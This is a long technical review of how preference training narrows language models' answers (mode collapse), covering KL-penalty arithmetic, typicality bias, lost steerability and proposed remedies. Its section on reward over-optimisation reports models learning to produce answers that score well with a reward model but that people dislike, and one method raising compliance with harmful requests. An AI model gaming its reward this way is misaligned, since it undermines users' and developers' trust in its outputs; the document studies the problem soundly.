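At β = 1, A's share of the answers is 60%, the same as its share of people's preferences. At β = 0.1 the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7 to 1, and A's share is 98.3%. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved this relationship for RLHF and DPO, and report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The formula gives these shares for majorities of different sizes:

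| People who prefer A | A's share at β = 1 | A's share at β = 0.1 | A's share at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The same arithmetic applies to wording. Slocum and colleagues argue that when people like two synonyms about equally, a trained model would still use one of them nearly all the time. If people prefer one synonym 51% of the time, this is true at β = 0.01 but not at β = 0.1, so the effect on near-ties depends heavily on β.

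Narrowing can also stop a model from solving problems. In another of their examples, 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, but one hard problem can only be solved with coordinates. A model that used coordinates 40% of the time would almost certainly try them at least once in 16 attempts. At β = 0.1, it would use them 1.7% of the time and have about a 24% chance of trying them at least once in 16 attempts.

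Amplifying the majority preference can remove noise. In the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed with one another 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement is probably random error. Amplification does harm when people disagree because their tastes or opinions differ, or because both answers are good.

The 60% example also depends on a neutral reference model. Suppose the reference model gives B nine times as often as A. At β = 1, A's share would be only 14%, although most people prefer it. At β = 0.1, it would be 87%. A β of about 0.16 would reproduce the 60% split, but a question with different reference odds would need a different β. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that this bias toward the reference model remains even when the reward model represents people's preferences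 perfectly. They call the extreme case, in which minority preferences almost disappear, preference collapse.

### When two answers earn the same reward

GX-Chen and colleagues showed that collapse can persist even if raters score all good answers equally. If A and B have the same reward, the exponential factor is 1 whatever β is, so the trained model keeps the reference model's odds of A over B.

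Suppose a reference model solves a mathematics problem with algebra 57% of the time, with a diagram 3% of the time, and wrongly the other 40%. Both methods earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0. With a small β, training removes nearly all the wrong answers, leaving about 95% algebra and 5% diagrams, the same 19 to 1 ratio as before. Lowering β further would remove the last few mistakes but would not change the ratio.

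With equal rewards, a rare good answer therefore stays rare, even if an earlier training stage made it rare. This may help explain why DPO and reinforcement learning recovered so little of the variety that the Olmo 3 Think model lost during SFT.

### Does the KL penalty prevent collapse?

According to the reply to Janus, the KL penalty should protect variety, and Raheja and Pochhi list maintaining diversity among its purposes. The formula partly supports this because an exponential is never zero, so every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability. Without the penalty, the best-scoring model would give only the answer with the highest reward, even if just 51% of people preferred it.

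But a non-zero probability can be too small to matter. In the 80% example at β = 0.1, the minority's answer appears about once in a million responses. A user who asked ten times, as NoveltyBench does, would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeing it. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore set a stricter test, which a model passes only if every high-reward answer has a high probability.

The penalty is a poor tool for keeping variety because it does two jobs with one setting. Slocum and colleagues split it into an entropy term, which rewards spreading probability over many answers, and a term that rewards answers the reference model finds likely. β is the weight of both. A developer who lowers β so that the model can learn more from the reward also lowers the reward for variety. (Separating the two weights is one of the remedies in the next section.)

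Raising β doesn't reliably increase variety either. GX-Chen and colleagues describe two good answers with rewards of 0.75 and 1, where the reference model gives the lower-reward answer about 6.7 times as often as the other. Variety is greatest at a β of about 0.13, where the two answers are equally likely. At lower values, the higher-reward answer is more likely, and at β = 0.01 the model gives it almost every time. At higher values, the lower-reward answer is more likely, with an 80% share of the two at β = 0.5.

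This could explain why variety fell when Kirk and colleagues increased the penalty. Their β may have been past the point of greatest variety. The explanation is incomplete, though, because a large enough penalty should return the model to the SFT model's wider range of answers.

### Raters prefer familiar text

*Verbalized Sampling* argues that a major cause of mode collapse is typicality bias, the tendency of raters to prefer familiar text. The idea draws on older psychology findings such as the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things they have encountered often.

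A base model's probabilities give a rough measure of how typical a text is, because the model learned them from an enormous body of writing. The paper therefore treats the reward as the answer's true usefulness plus a bonus for typicality, with weight α:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

Putting this reward into the formula for the best model gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

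The bonus raises the reference model's probabilities to a power greater than 1, which makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer, much as a low temperature does. If the reference model gives two equally useful answers 60% and 40% of the time, training without typicality bias would keep that split. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the power is 6.7, and the more typical answer's share rises to about 94%.

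The value of 0.57 comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. *Verbalized Sampling* took 6,874 pairs of responses with the same prompt and correctness rating, and tested whether the response to which a base model assigned a higher probability also got the higher helpfulness rating. On average it did, and the estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a margin of 0.07.

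That is good evidence that raters favour likely text, but weaker evidence about the size of the effect on trained models. Of two equally correct responses, the clearer one may be both more likely and more helpful, so part of α may reflect real quality. The estimate also used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole response. If the bonus depends on the average, the power for a 200-token answer would be about 1.03, not 6.7. Typicality bias could then be strong for one-word answers but much weaker for stories.

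Collecting more ratings would not remove the bias because, as Skobelev and colleagues point out, a reward model that learned people's preferences perfectly would learn the bias too.

### What happens as training continues

The formula describes only the end point of training. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a training step that increases the penalised reward also reduces the KL divergence between the model and π*. On average, each step therefore moves the model closer to the narrow target, and stopping early leaves it between its starting point and that target. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early can't fully remove the bias, because the model has still been moving towards a biased target.

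Training can narrow a model's answers more than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. The formula predicts that the model will keep its original odds. Instead, across several values of β and several repeats, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which was the more likely answer from the base model. Chance may be responsible, because a number that happens to come up more often in one batch gets more reinforcement and so comes up more often in the next.

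The narrowing can also spread between prompts. The formula treats each prompt separately, but the same weights produce the answers to all of them. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tracked models during reinforcement learning and found that they lost variety even on questions they had not yet solved, where no correct answer had earned a reward. Given the same number of samples, the trained model eventually solved fewer of its own training questions than the base model did.

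Not every training method narrows a model's answers over time. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) compared GRPO and RFT on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to the same prompt against one another, while RFT fine-tunes a model on its own outputs. In three repeats, variety fell between the first and last checkpoints with GRPO and rose with RFT. Some of the rise may come from mistakes, since each GSM8K question has one right answer and a less accurate model gives a wider range of answers.

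### Losing the ability to take another view

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether longer training also damages steerability, a model's ability to give a different answer on request. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite ends of a cultural value. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions cover six values, including individualism and attitudes to authority.

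For each value, they trained one copy of a model towards one end and another copy towards the other. They used SFT on Llama-3.1, Gemma-4 and GPT-4.1 mini, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1. They then tested checkpoints from throughout training on questions the models had not seen, including all the questions about work and family, and measured three things:

- The default is how often the model chooses the trained side when the prompt doesn't ask for either.
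- Steerability is how often the model follows both instructions when one prompt asks for the first view and another asks for the opposite.
- Recognition is how often the model can identify which answer expresses each view.

SFT changed the models' default answers first. All three models chose the trained side on nearly every question within a small fraction of the first epoch, which is unsurprising because SFT on one-sided examples rewards this behaviour. The loss of steerability is more worrying, since the training examples contained nothing about ignoring instructions. Over three epochs, Llama-3.1's steerability fell from 88% to 0.9% and its recognition from 76% to 11%.

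However, multiple-choice questions overstate the loss. Dierking and colleagues also had Llama-3.1 answer in its own words, and an AI judge rated each answer from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced. In the table, a 7 means full support for the trained side in the third column and for the opposite side, which the model had been prompted to support, in the last column.

| SFT updates | Steerability, multiple choice | Default, own words | Follows the opposite instruction, own words |
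|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 4.00 | 6.28 |
| 48 | 27% | 5.54 | 5.94 |
| 1,314 | 0.7% | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| End of training | 0.9% | 6.09 | 5.12 |

After 1,314 updates, the model almost never chose the opposite side's option when asked, but it could still argue weakly for that side. Its free-form answers had also shifted towards the trained side, even though it had trained only on multiple-choice questions.

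Dierking and colleagues also varied the KL penalty for DPO and RLHF. Their β is the inverse of the usual β, so their DPO values of 0.5 to 20 correspond to penalty weights of 2 down to 0.05. Steerability and recognition stayed above 80% at a weight of 2, but both fell below 25% at 0.05. The model's default answers collapsed almost completely at every weight. The stronger penalty therefore preserved the model's ability to take the other view on request, but not its tendency to do so unprompted.

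The RLHF penalties ranged from 0.2, the strongest, to 0.001, the weakest. By default, the models chose the trained side on 52% of questions at 0.2, barely above the 50% before training, and on 92% at 0.001. On multiple-choice questions, steerability fell during training at every setting, and faster with weaker penalties. But when the models answered in their own words, the loss depended on how long they were trained, not on the penalty. At every setting, steerability was still close to its original level of 6.28 after 48 updates, but had fallen to between 4.30 and 5.50 by the end of training. The models with strong penalties were among the least steerable.

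A reward model can also lose a minority preference before RLHF begins. In some runs, the preference data favoured one side on 75% of the questions and the other on 25%. The reward model learned to favour the majority side on most questions, including new ones. At a penalty of 0.001, the final model's default was as one-sided as with unanimous data. With a 55/45 split, the reward models were close to guessing, and the default reached only 70%.

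### Can't or won't?

A model might fail to take the opposite view because it refuses or because it can no longer tell which answer expresses that view. On the cultural questions, most failures to take the opposite view came with a failure to recognize it, and few looked like refusals. A short round of further training on recognition questions alone restored both abilities.

This suggests a close link, but Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove that losing recognition causes the loss of steerability. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so training on one could have helped directly with the other. Their second experiment also complicates the explanation. They trained Llama-3.1 towards the majority views of particular groups in US opinion surveys, such as very liberal Democrats. On political questions, the model became less steerable (from 46% to 31%)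 but better at recognising the other view (from 13% to 33%).

These experiments used a deliberately one-sided signal, with only one training run per value and side in each setting. Commercial post-training mixes many goals, so a particular chatbot may not suffer the near-total losses seen here. The experiments do show that checking only a model's default behavior would miss a second kind of damage, which can keep growing after the default has stopped changing.

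### When more training makes answers worse

Longer preference training can reduce quality as well as variety. A reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model trained hard against it can learn to produce answers that score well but people don't like, a problem called reward over-optimisation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the best-known early study, in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. As training continued, the ordinary reward model's score kept rising while the stronger one's eventually fell.

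DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it shows the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against human-written ones. As the models moved further from the reference model, quality rose and then fell. With a weak KL penalty, most runs peaked a quarter of the way through the first epoch, when the models had seen only a quarter of the training data.

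The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, began to decline almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model held up better. The usual training statistics, loss and accuracy at telling preferred responses from rejected ones, had little relation to the quality of the summaries, so a developer who relied on them could easily train past the best point.

The causes probably differ between RLHF and DPO. In RLHF, the model writes new responses, and the reward model may overrate the ones that are unlike anything it learned from. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) attributes DPO's decline instead to overfitting a fixed set of preference pairs. Raheja and Pochhi add that DPO's KL constraint holds only at the theoretical end point of training, so it doesn't actively restrain the model before then.

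*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) found a similar decline on the same summarisation task. Models trained with earlier DPO-type methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the data, then got worse as they moved away from the reference model.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a much faster decline in a model trained with GRPO on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%, while the training reward rose. The KL divergence from the reference model was only about 0.007 at step 45, so a model can get much worse while still appearing close to the reference. On a larger set of 320 questions, the finished model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only four of its earlier mistakes. Its answers were also 86 words longer on average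 and contained more citations and legal jargon.

An imperfect reward does not always end up doing harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so choosing its highest-scoring answers would do no harm. Depending on where the errors lie, quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Harm comes from errors that favour particular kinds of answer, such as long ones or ones that sound like a lawyer wrote them.

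## Which changes to training preserve alternatives?

Developers can preserve more alternatives by changing what training rewards or which examples it uses. The usual, simpler advice is to strengthen the KL penalty and stop training earlier, which can reduce narrowing but also limits improvement. Several newer methods lose less quality in small tests. However, independent tests are rare, and one found that a well-known method didn't increase variety.

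### A stronger penalty or a shorter run

A stronger penalty and a shorter training run both keep the model closer to its starting point. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that developers can't freely raise the penalty's strength, β, because a model held closer to the original fits people's preferences less well.

A stronger penalty sometimes lowers accuracy without preserving alternatives any better. In the earlier mathematics problem, the reference model solves the problem with algebra 19 times as often as with a diagram, and gets it wrong 40% of the time. The best-scoring model would be wrong about once in 33,000 answers at β = 0.1 and about 20% of the time at β = 1, but the 19 to 1 ratio would be the same at both settings.

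The penalty helps more when good answers earn different rewards. In small simulations by GX-Chen and colleagues, a high β spread the model's probability over more of the high-reward answers, though not evenly, and also made low-reward answers more common. Results from language models are mixed. A strong penalty kept DPO models steerable in the cultural-values experiment, but Kirk and colleagues found that it reduced variety in summaries.

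Early stopping has somewhat better support. The DPO models that summarised Reddit posts often performed best a quarter of the way through the first epoch, so stopping there would not have reduced quality. In the RLHF runs by Dierking and colleagues, models could still argue for the opposite view after 48 updates, whatever the penalty, but they did so less well by the end of the runs. Their SFT models, however, chose the trained side on nearly every question almost immediately, so stopping early enough to prevent this would have left them barely trained.

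Developers can also change how the penalty measures distance from the reference model. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that this helps reasoning models stay varied. GX-Chen and colleagues are more sceptical about one common alternative, the forward KL divergence, which swaps the two models in the formula. They show that either version can favour a single answer or several, depending mainly on β, the rewards and the reference model's probabilities.

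### Separating the two jobs of the KL penalty

Soft Preference Learning, a method from Slocum and colleagues, gives the two parts of the KL penalty separate weights. Training maximises

average reward + α × H(π) − β × H(π, π_ref)

Here H(π) is the entropy, which rewards variety, and H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which penalises answers that the reference model finds unlikely. If α equals β, the two terms add up to the ordinary KL penalty. The best possible model is now

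π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α)

In the earlier example, where 60% of people prefer answer A but the reference model favours B, A's share under the ordinary penalty was 87% at β = 0.1 and 14% at β = 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, A's share is 55%. The large α stops training from exaggerating the majority's preference, and the small β limits the effect of the reference model's bias.

In theory, the method is equivalent to sampling from a DPO model at a temperature of α/β, with the temperature applied to whole answers. Ordinary temperature acts on each token separately, so a long answer has hundreds of chances to go wrong. With ordinary temperature set to 1.4, one of the DPO model's two-sentence stories about a doctor broke down into fragments of code.

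Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on human preferences and sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They paired three measures of quality with three of variety. In all nine pairings, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature. In six of them, it also beat every other sampling method they tried. Quality still fell at high values of α, and the best results came from values between β and 1.

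The extra variety also helped with hard mathematics problems. Each model made 128 attempts at each problem, which counted as solved if any attempt was right. On the hardest GSM8K problems, Soft Preference Learning beat ordinary DPO by 10% and needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. On easy and medium problems, ordinary DPO did best, since a model that is usually right gains little from trying something else.

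### Giving rare good answers more credit

Separate weights don't fully solve the problem of a good answer that the reference model rarely gives. GX-Chen and colleagues' method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), addresses it by changing the rewards. A developer sets a threshold for a good answer. Within each batch, the software picks an anchor z, the good answer that the reference model finds most likely, and gives every good answer y the reward

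r(z) + β ln(π_ref(z) / π_ref(y))

Answers below the threshold keep their old rewards. In the algebra example, with β = 0.1, an algebra solution gets a reward of 1, while a diagram gets 1 + 0.1 × ln 19, or about 1.29. The bonus of about 0.29 exactly offsets the reference model's higher probability of using algebra, so the best-scoring model uses both methods equally often. At β = 0.001, a bonus of about 0.003 would have the same effect.

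MARA worked well on the task of outputting 1 or 2 at random, where many runs gave both numbers about equally often. The results on open-ended requests are less clear. In that experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to RLOO, an ordinary reinforcement learning method. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user conversations and tested it on a separate set of prompts.

| Training | Functionally distinct answers | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Reward from a separate model |
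|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.01 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 1.17 |
| GRPO | 3.96 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 1.32 |
| RLOO | 3.88 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 1.28 |
| MARA, ordinary KL | 4.14 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 1.45 |
| MARA, forward KL | 4.62 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 1.60 |

With the ordinary KL penalty, MARA's gain in distinct answers over RLOO is about the size of the standard error. The gain with forward KL is larger, but the table includes no RLOO run with that penalty, so some of the gain may come from the penalty itself. Embeddings show no gain in variety of meaning, possibly because MARA evens out the probabilities of exact texts, so a plot with many more acceptable wordings than another will still appear far more often.

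Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute mode collapse to a feedback loop in which common answers get more reinforcement simply because they appear in more samples. Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by that answer's share of the current batch. Suppose 16 attempts at a problem produce 12 correct algebra solutions and four correct diagrams. Each algebra solution receives 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each diagram receives 1/0.25, or 4. Both methods receive 16 in total, so algebra gets no extra reinforcement for being more common.

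Sinha and colleagues go too far in arguing that collapse is inevitable without such a correction, even when all good answers earn the same reward. In their equation, an answer's update depends on how far its reward exceeds the current average. Once every answer is correct, none exceeds the average and the equation predicts no further change, though chance differences between batches could still complete the collapse.

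The experiments by Sinha and colleagues are more convincing. They added the correction to GRPO and tested the trained models on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid solutions, all known in advance. They measured the share of those solutions that each model found. FlowRL is an earlier method that also tries to make the frequency of each answer match its reward.

| Puzzle | GRPO | FlowRL | GRPO with scaling |
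|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit some data | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules that fit genetic observations | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

The size of the gain depends on the settings. On the causal graphs, 15 combinations of batch size and scaling limit gave results from 17.6% to 43.9%, and the table shows the best result.

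In tests on drug discovery, both MARA and inverse probability scaling found more high-reward molecules than an established method called REINVENT. But the two sets of results are hard to reconcile. On one task, REINVENT needed about 1,400 evaluations to find 100 good molecules in GX-Chen and colleagues' test but failed to find 100 within 5,000 evaluations in Sinha and colleagues' test, so the set-ups probably differed.

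Inverse probability scaling also works only if answers repeat. Sixteen stories with different wording would each make up a sixteenth of the batch, and dividing by that share would multiply every story's reward by 16. A developer would first have to group the stories by plot or some other feature.

The target can also be a problem, because the method aims to produce each answer in proportion to its reward. If ten excellent answers each had a reward of 1 and 1,000 mediocre ones each had a reward of 0.1, the mediocre ones would make up 91% of the output, so the method is safest when bad answers get no reward.

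### Choosing different preference pairs

Lanchantin and colleagues' method, Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), leaves the DPO loss alone and changes only the pairs of responses it learns from:

1. The model writes many responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. The software takes the most unusual response from the top part of the reward range as the preferred one.
3. It takes the most ordinary response from the bottom part as the rejected one.

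A setting called ρ controls the width of the high-scoring and low-scoring ranges. If the scores run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%, the preferred response comes from those scoring at least 7 and the rejected one from those scoring at most 3. At ρ = 0, the method is ordinary DPO. To decide which response is most unusual, developers can use each response's probability under the model, the rarity of its words or an AI judge.

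In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 10,000 fictional people, each with a first name, a city of birth and a job. Before further training, the model named more than 10% of them "Astrid". After DPO on freshly generated responses, an average of 8.5% of the values in its valid output were distinct across the three attributes, compared with 54.1% after DivPO. That is a difference of 45.6 percentage points, or a more than sixfold increase, though the paper's abstract describes it as "45.6% more diverse".

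Another test asked for five words that could appear in a story with a given title. At ρ = 30%, DivPO's lists had 74.6% more unique words than DPO's, and a reward model scored them 6.4% lower. The original Llama model then wrote full stories from the word lists. Stories based on DivPO's lists had only 15% more unique words than those based on DPO's, and scored about 2% lower. At ρ = 50%, they had 30% more unique words and scored 7% lower.

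In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) tested DivPO on three fine-tuned models, including the Llama model from the original DivPO experiments, and found no improvement. They compared it with their own method, ReDiPO, on the 100 hand-curated NoveltyBench prompts. The table shows the average number of distinct answers.

| Model | Base model | Fine-tuned model | After DivPO | After ReDiPO |
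|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.23 | 7.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 4.97 | 7.42 |

Samuel and colleagues' explanation is that DivPO can choose only among answers the fine-tuned model still gives. ReDiPO also samples from the base model, then has the fine-tuned model rewrite those answers in its own style. It removes unsafe and low-quality answers, pairs those with similar reward scores, and favours the answer in each pair that is less like its closest neighbour. Samuel and colleagues were promoting a rival method and ran each version only once, but the gap between 2.57 and the base model's 8.78 is hard to dismiss.

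ReDiPO has drawbacks too. Llama's accuracy at following checkable instructions fell from 74% to 68%, and Qwen's score for multi-turn conversation fell from 7.45 to 7.04 out of 10. The rewriting step also loses some ideas. In a small human check, Qwen's rewrites kept the original topic fully or partly in only 70% of cases.

Those drawbacks are small compared with those of DDPO, which gives more weight to pairs with an unusual preferred response. On Qwen3-4B, DDPO reached 6.83 distinct answers, compared with 5.88 for a matching ReDiPO run. However, the DDPO model complied with 29.6% of harmful requests, up from 4.2% before training, while the ReDiPO model complied with 7.5%.

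*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method that sets a target for how often a model should use each successful approach. By default, the target is the square root of the reference model's odds, so a 19 to 1 preference becomes about 4.4 to 1. On tasks such as online shopping, agents trained this way succeeded more often and in more ways than agents trained on the same data with DPO or two versions of DivPO.

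### Training on the answers people give

SFT can restore variety when its examples reflect the range of answers a developer wants. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned two Gemma and two Qwen models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked the model to choose one of the listed answers. Before fine-tuning, three models had median collision ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, where 1 is the human level and higher values mean mode collapse. With more than about 3,000 examples, the ratios for all four models stayed within 10% of 1 on all three surveys.

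Training on too few examples can move a model further from the human level. Qwen3.5-2B started closest to that level, but on one survey its ratio rose to 2.22 early in training before it recovered.

In a second experiment, the models learned from people's solutions to programming problems. Before this training, both Gemma models wrote programs that were too alike, while both Qwen models wrote programs that were too varied. The initial ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and all four moved closer to 1.

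Skobelev and colleagues explain why SFT can leave a model's answers either more or less varied than people's. Suppose people split 70/30 between two answers. The collision probability, the chance that two randomly drawn answers match, is then 0.58. A model that has learned too little and still splits 50/50 has a collision probability of 0.50, so it is over-dispersed. One that splits 85/15 has a collision probability of 0.75, which is mode collapse. Random variation between training runs only raises the average collision probability. If half the runs end at 90/10 and half at 50/50, their average split is correct, but their average collision probability is 0.66.

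The gap between the two collision probabilities provably can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human answers to the model's. A divergence of 0.01 allows a gap of at most 0.1. SFT reduces this divergence, so with enough representative data the model's variety must approach the human level.

This is consistent with Olmo 3's large loss of diversity at SFT. The Think model's SFT examples came from two other models, so learning them well meant learning a narrow range. The proof doesn't cover a later round of preference training, which could narrow the answers again. Survey answers are also unusually easy to collect, while few datasets contain hundreds of human stories written for the same prompt.

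With ordinary data, developers can change the SFT loss instead. Ordinary SFT keeps pushing each training token's probability towards 100%, even when other tokens would also fit. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) proposes a loss called TOFU, which is calculated from sharpened probabilities, so a token at 80% might count as 94% and get a weaker push. TOFU also gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts well, so rare patterns in the data have relatively more influence.

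On short instructions, ordinary SFT raised the overlap in wording between Llama 3.1 8B's answers from 12.2 to 44.5 on a 100-point scale. TOFU raised it only to 20.9, but an AI judge rated the quality of its answers 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.2 for ordinary SFT. On the GSM8K math problems, Qwen-2.5-Math-7B trained with TOFU solved 88% at least once in several attempts, compared with 82% after ordinary SFT, but its average success rate per attempt was 47% rather than 60%. Klypa and Cherednichenko did not test whether the extra variety survives later reinforcement learning.

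*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* starts earlier, adding descriptions of meaning to the pretraining documents to preserve the range of those descriptions through post-training. The paper reports that ordinary SFT reduces variety more in larger models, so results from small models may understate the problem.

### Setting a target for viewpoints

For contested questions, a developer may want to decide how often each view appears. Dierking and colleagues' method, stance-distribution matching, adds a second penalty to RLHF when the model's answers stray from a chosen mix of views. One AI judge identifies the prompts the mix applies to, and another places each answer on a scale between two opposing views.

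In theory, the penalty changes only how often each view appears, without changing which answers the model prefers within a view. The result is a compromise between the mix that ordinary RLHF would produce and the target:

share of a view ∝ (share under RLHF)^(1 − w) × (target share)^w

The weight w grows with the strength of the new penalty. If a model would express one view 98% of the time after ordinary RLHF, and the target is an even split, then with a w of 0.5 it would still express that view 87.5% of the time. A moderate penalty may therefore achieve less than a developer expects.

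The only test so far is preliminary. In two settings, Dierking and colleagues rewarded a Llama 3 8B model for favouring one side of a cultural value and set a target mix of views for a different value. The model learned the rewarded view and moved closer to the target mix on the other value.

However, the method compares the target with answers pooled from many prompts. A model could meet an even target by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest. Dierking and colleagues consider this appropriate, since users rarely need a different opinion each time they repeat a question, but the method may not fix mode collapse on any single prompt.

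Steerability may be easier to repair than a one-sided default. Dierking and colleagues briefly trained Llama-3.1 on recognition questions, which raised both recognition and steerability from almost zero to above 90% on new questions but left the model's one-sided default largely unchanged. Similar prompts may explain some of the recovery, but the method is still promising for a developer who wants a firm default that users can override.

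### Same story, different words

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, examined the emotional arcs and types of opening in stories, two features that the usual diversity measures don't capture. Both features still collapsed in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. A preliminary analysis suggested that the training signal contained hidden preferences for certain arcs and openings, which training amplified.

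This weakens the evidence for several of the methods above, at least for fiction. DivPO's story results count unique words, and TOFU's main results measure overlap in wording. Both scores could improve even if every story still opened with the weather and moved from grief to acceptance. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier research for measuring repeated words and embedding distances without deciding which features of a story were worth preserving.

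Measures of meaning can also disagree. In the Olmo 3 study by Karouzos and colleagues, the embeddings of the final Think model's stories had become much more alike, but the stories still scored as logically distinct on a test of whether texts contradict or imply one another.

This objection applies less to the results on surveys and HypoSpace, because their answers are easy to tell apart and count. For fiction, a developer would need to check arcs and openings directly, since a method that improves one diversity score may leave the others unchanged.

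## Can variety be recovered without retraining?

Much of the lost variety can be recovered without retraining, at least for short answers. A fine-tuned model that gives the same answer every time may still list many others when a prompt asks for several at once, and software can then choose among them. Raising the temperature is simpler but helps little once one answer dominates. Dropping the chat format or using the base model can also add variety, but most users of commercial models can do neither.

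### Why a higher temperature is not enough

Sampling at temperature t raises each token's probability to the power 1/t, then rescales the results to add up to 1 (*Improving Diversity in Language Models*, 2025). At a temperature of 2, the odds between any two tokens shrink to their square root. If "lighthouse" was 1,000 times as likely as "farm", it is still about 32 times as likely.

Nonsense gains much more than "farm" does. Suppose the vocabulary also contains 50,000 tokens that make no sense at this point, each 100 million times less likely than "lighthouse":

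| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "lighthouse" | 99.85% | 16.6% |
| "farm" | 0.10% | 0.5% |
| Any nonsense token | 0.05% | 82.9% |

Software can cut off the nonsense with methods such as nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a set share of the probability, often 95%. But at temperature 1, "lighthouse" alone has more than 95% of the probability, so a cut made at that temperature also removes "farm".

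Real gaps can be far wider than 1,000 to 1. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to give one answer 70% of the time and another 30%, but the model favoured the first by over a million to one. The researchers estimate that restoring the 70/30 split would take a temperature near 17, while the interface allows at most 2.

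Where the gap is smaller, raising the temperature does add variety, but it has drawbacks. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) had to raise OLMo's temperature to about 1.9 before its output was as varied as the training text, and by then the output resembled that text less closely. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), a model given 100 attempts at each programming problem did best at a temperature of 2.6, where it solved 91% of the problems. Its correct programs were still much more alike in structure than those of a version retrained for variety, and its results fell steeply near 3.0.

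### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a method of the same name that changes only the prompt:

1. The prompt asks for, say, five jokes about coffee, each with its probability.
2. The model writes all five jokes and their probabilities in a single response.
3. Software draws a joke from the list, either evenly or in proportion to the stated probabilities.
4. To get more jokes, the user repeats the request or asks for five more in the same conversation.

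The method leaves typicality bias in place and relies on the fact that the most typical reply to "Tell me a joke about coffee" is one particular joke, while the most typical reply to a request for five is a list of different jokes.

The creative-writing tests used 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, with 30 answers per prompt. The table shows how much the answers varied in meaning, measured with embeddings on a scale from 0 to 100, and how different people rated two answers, on a scale from 1 to 4.

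| Task | Embeddings: one answer per call | Plain list | List with probabilities | People: one answer per call | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

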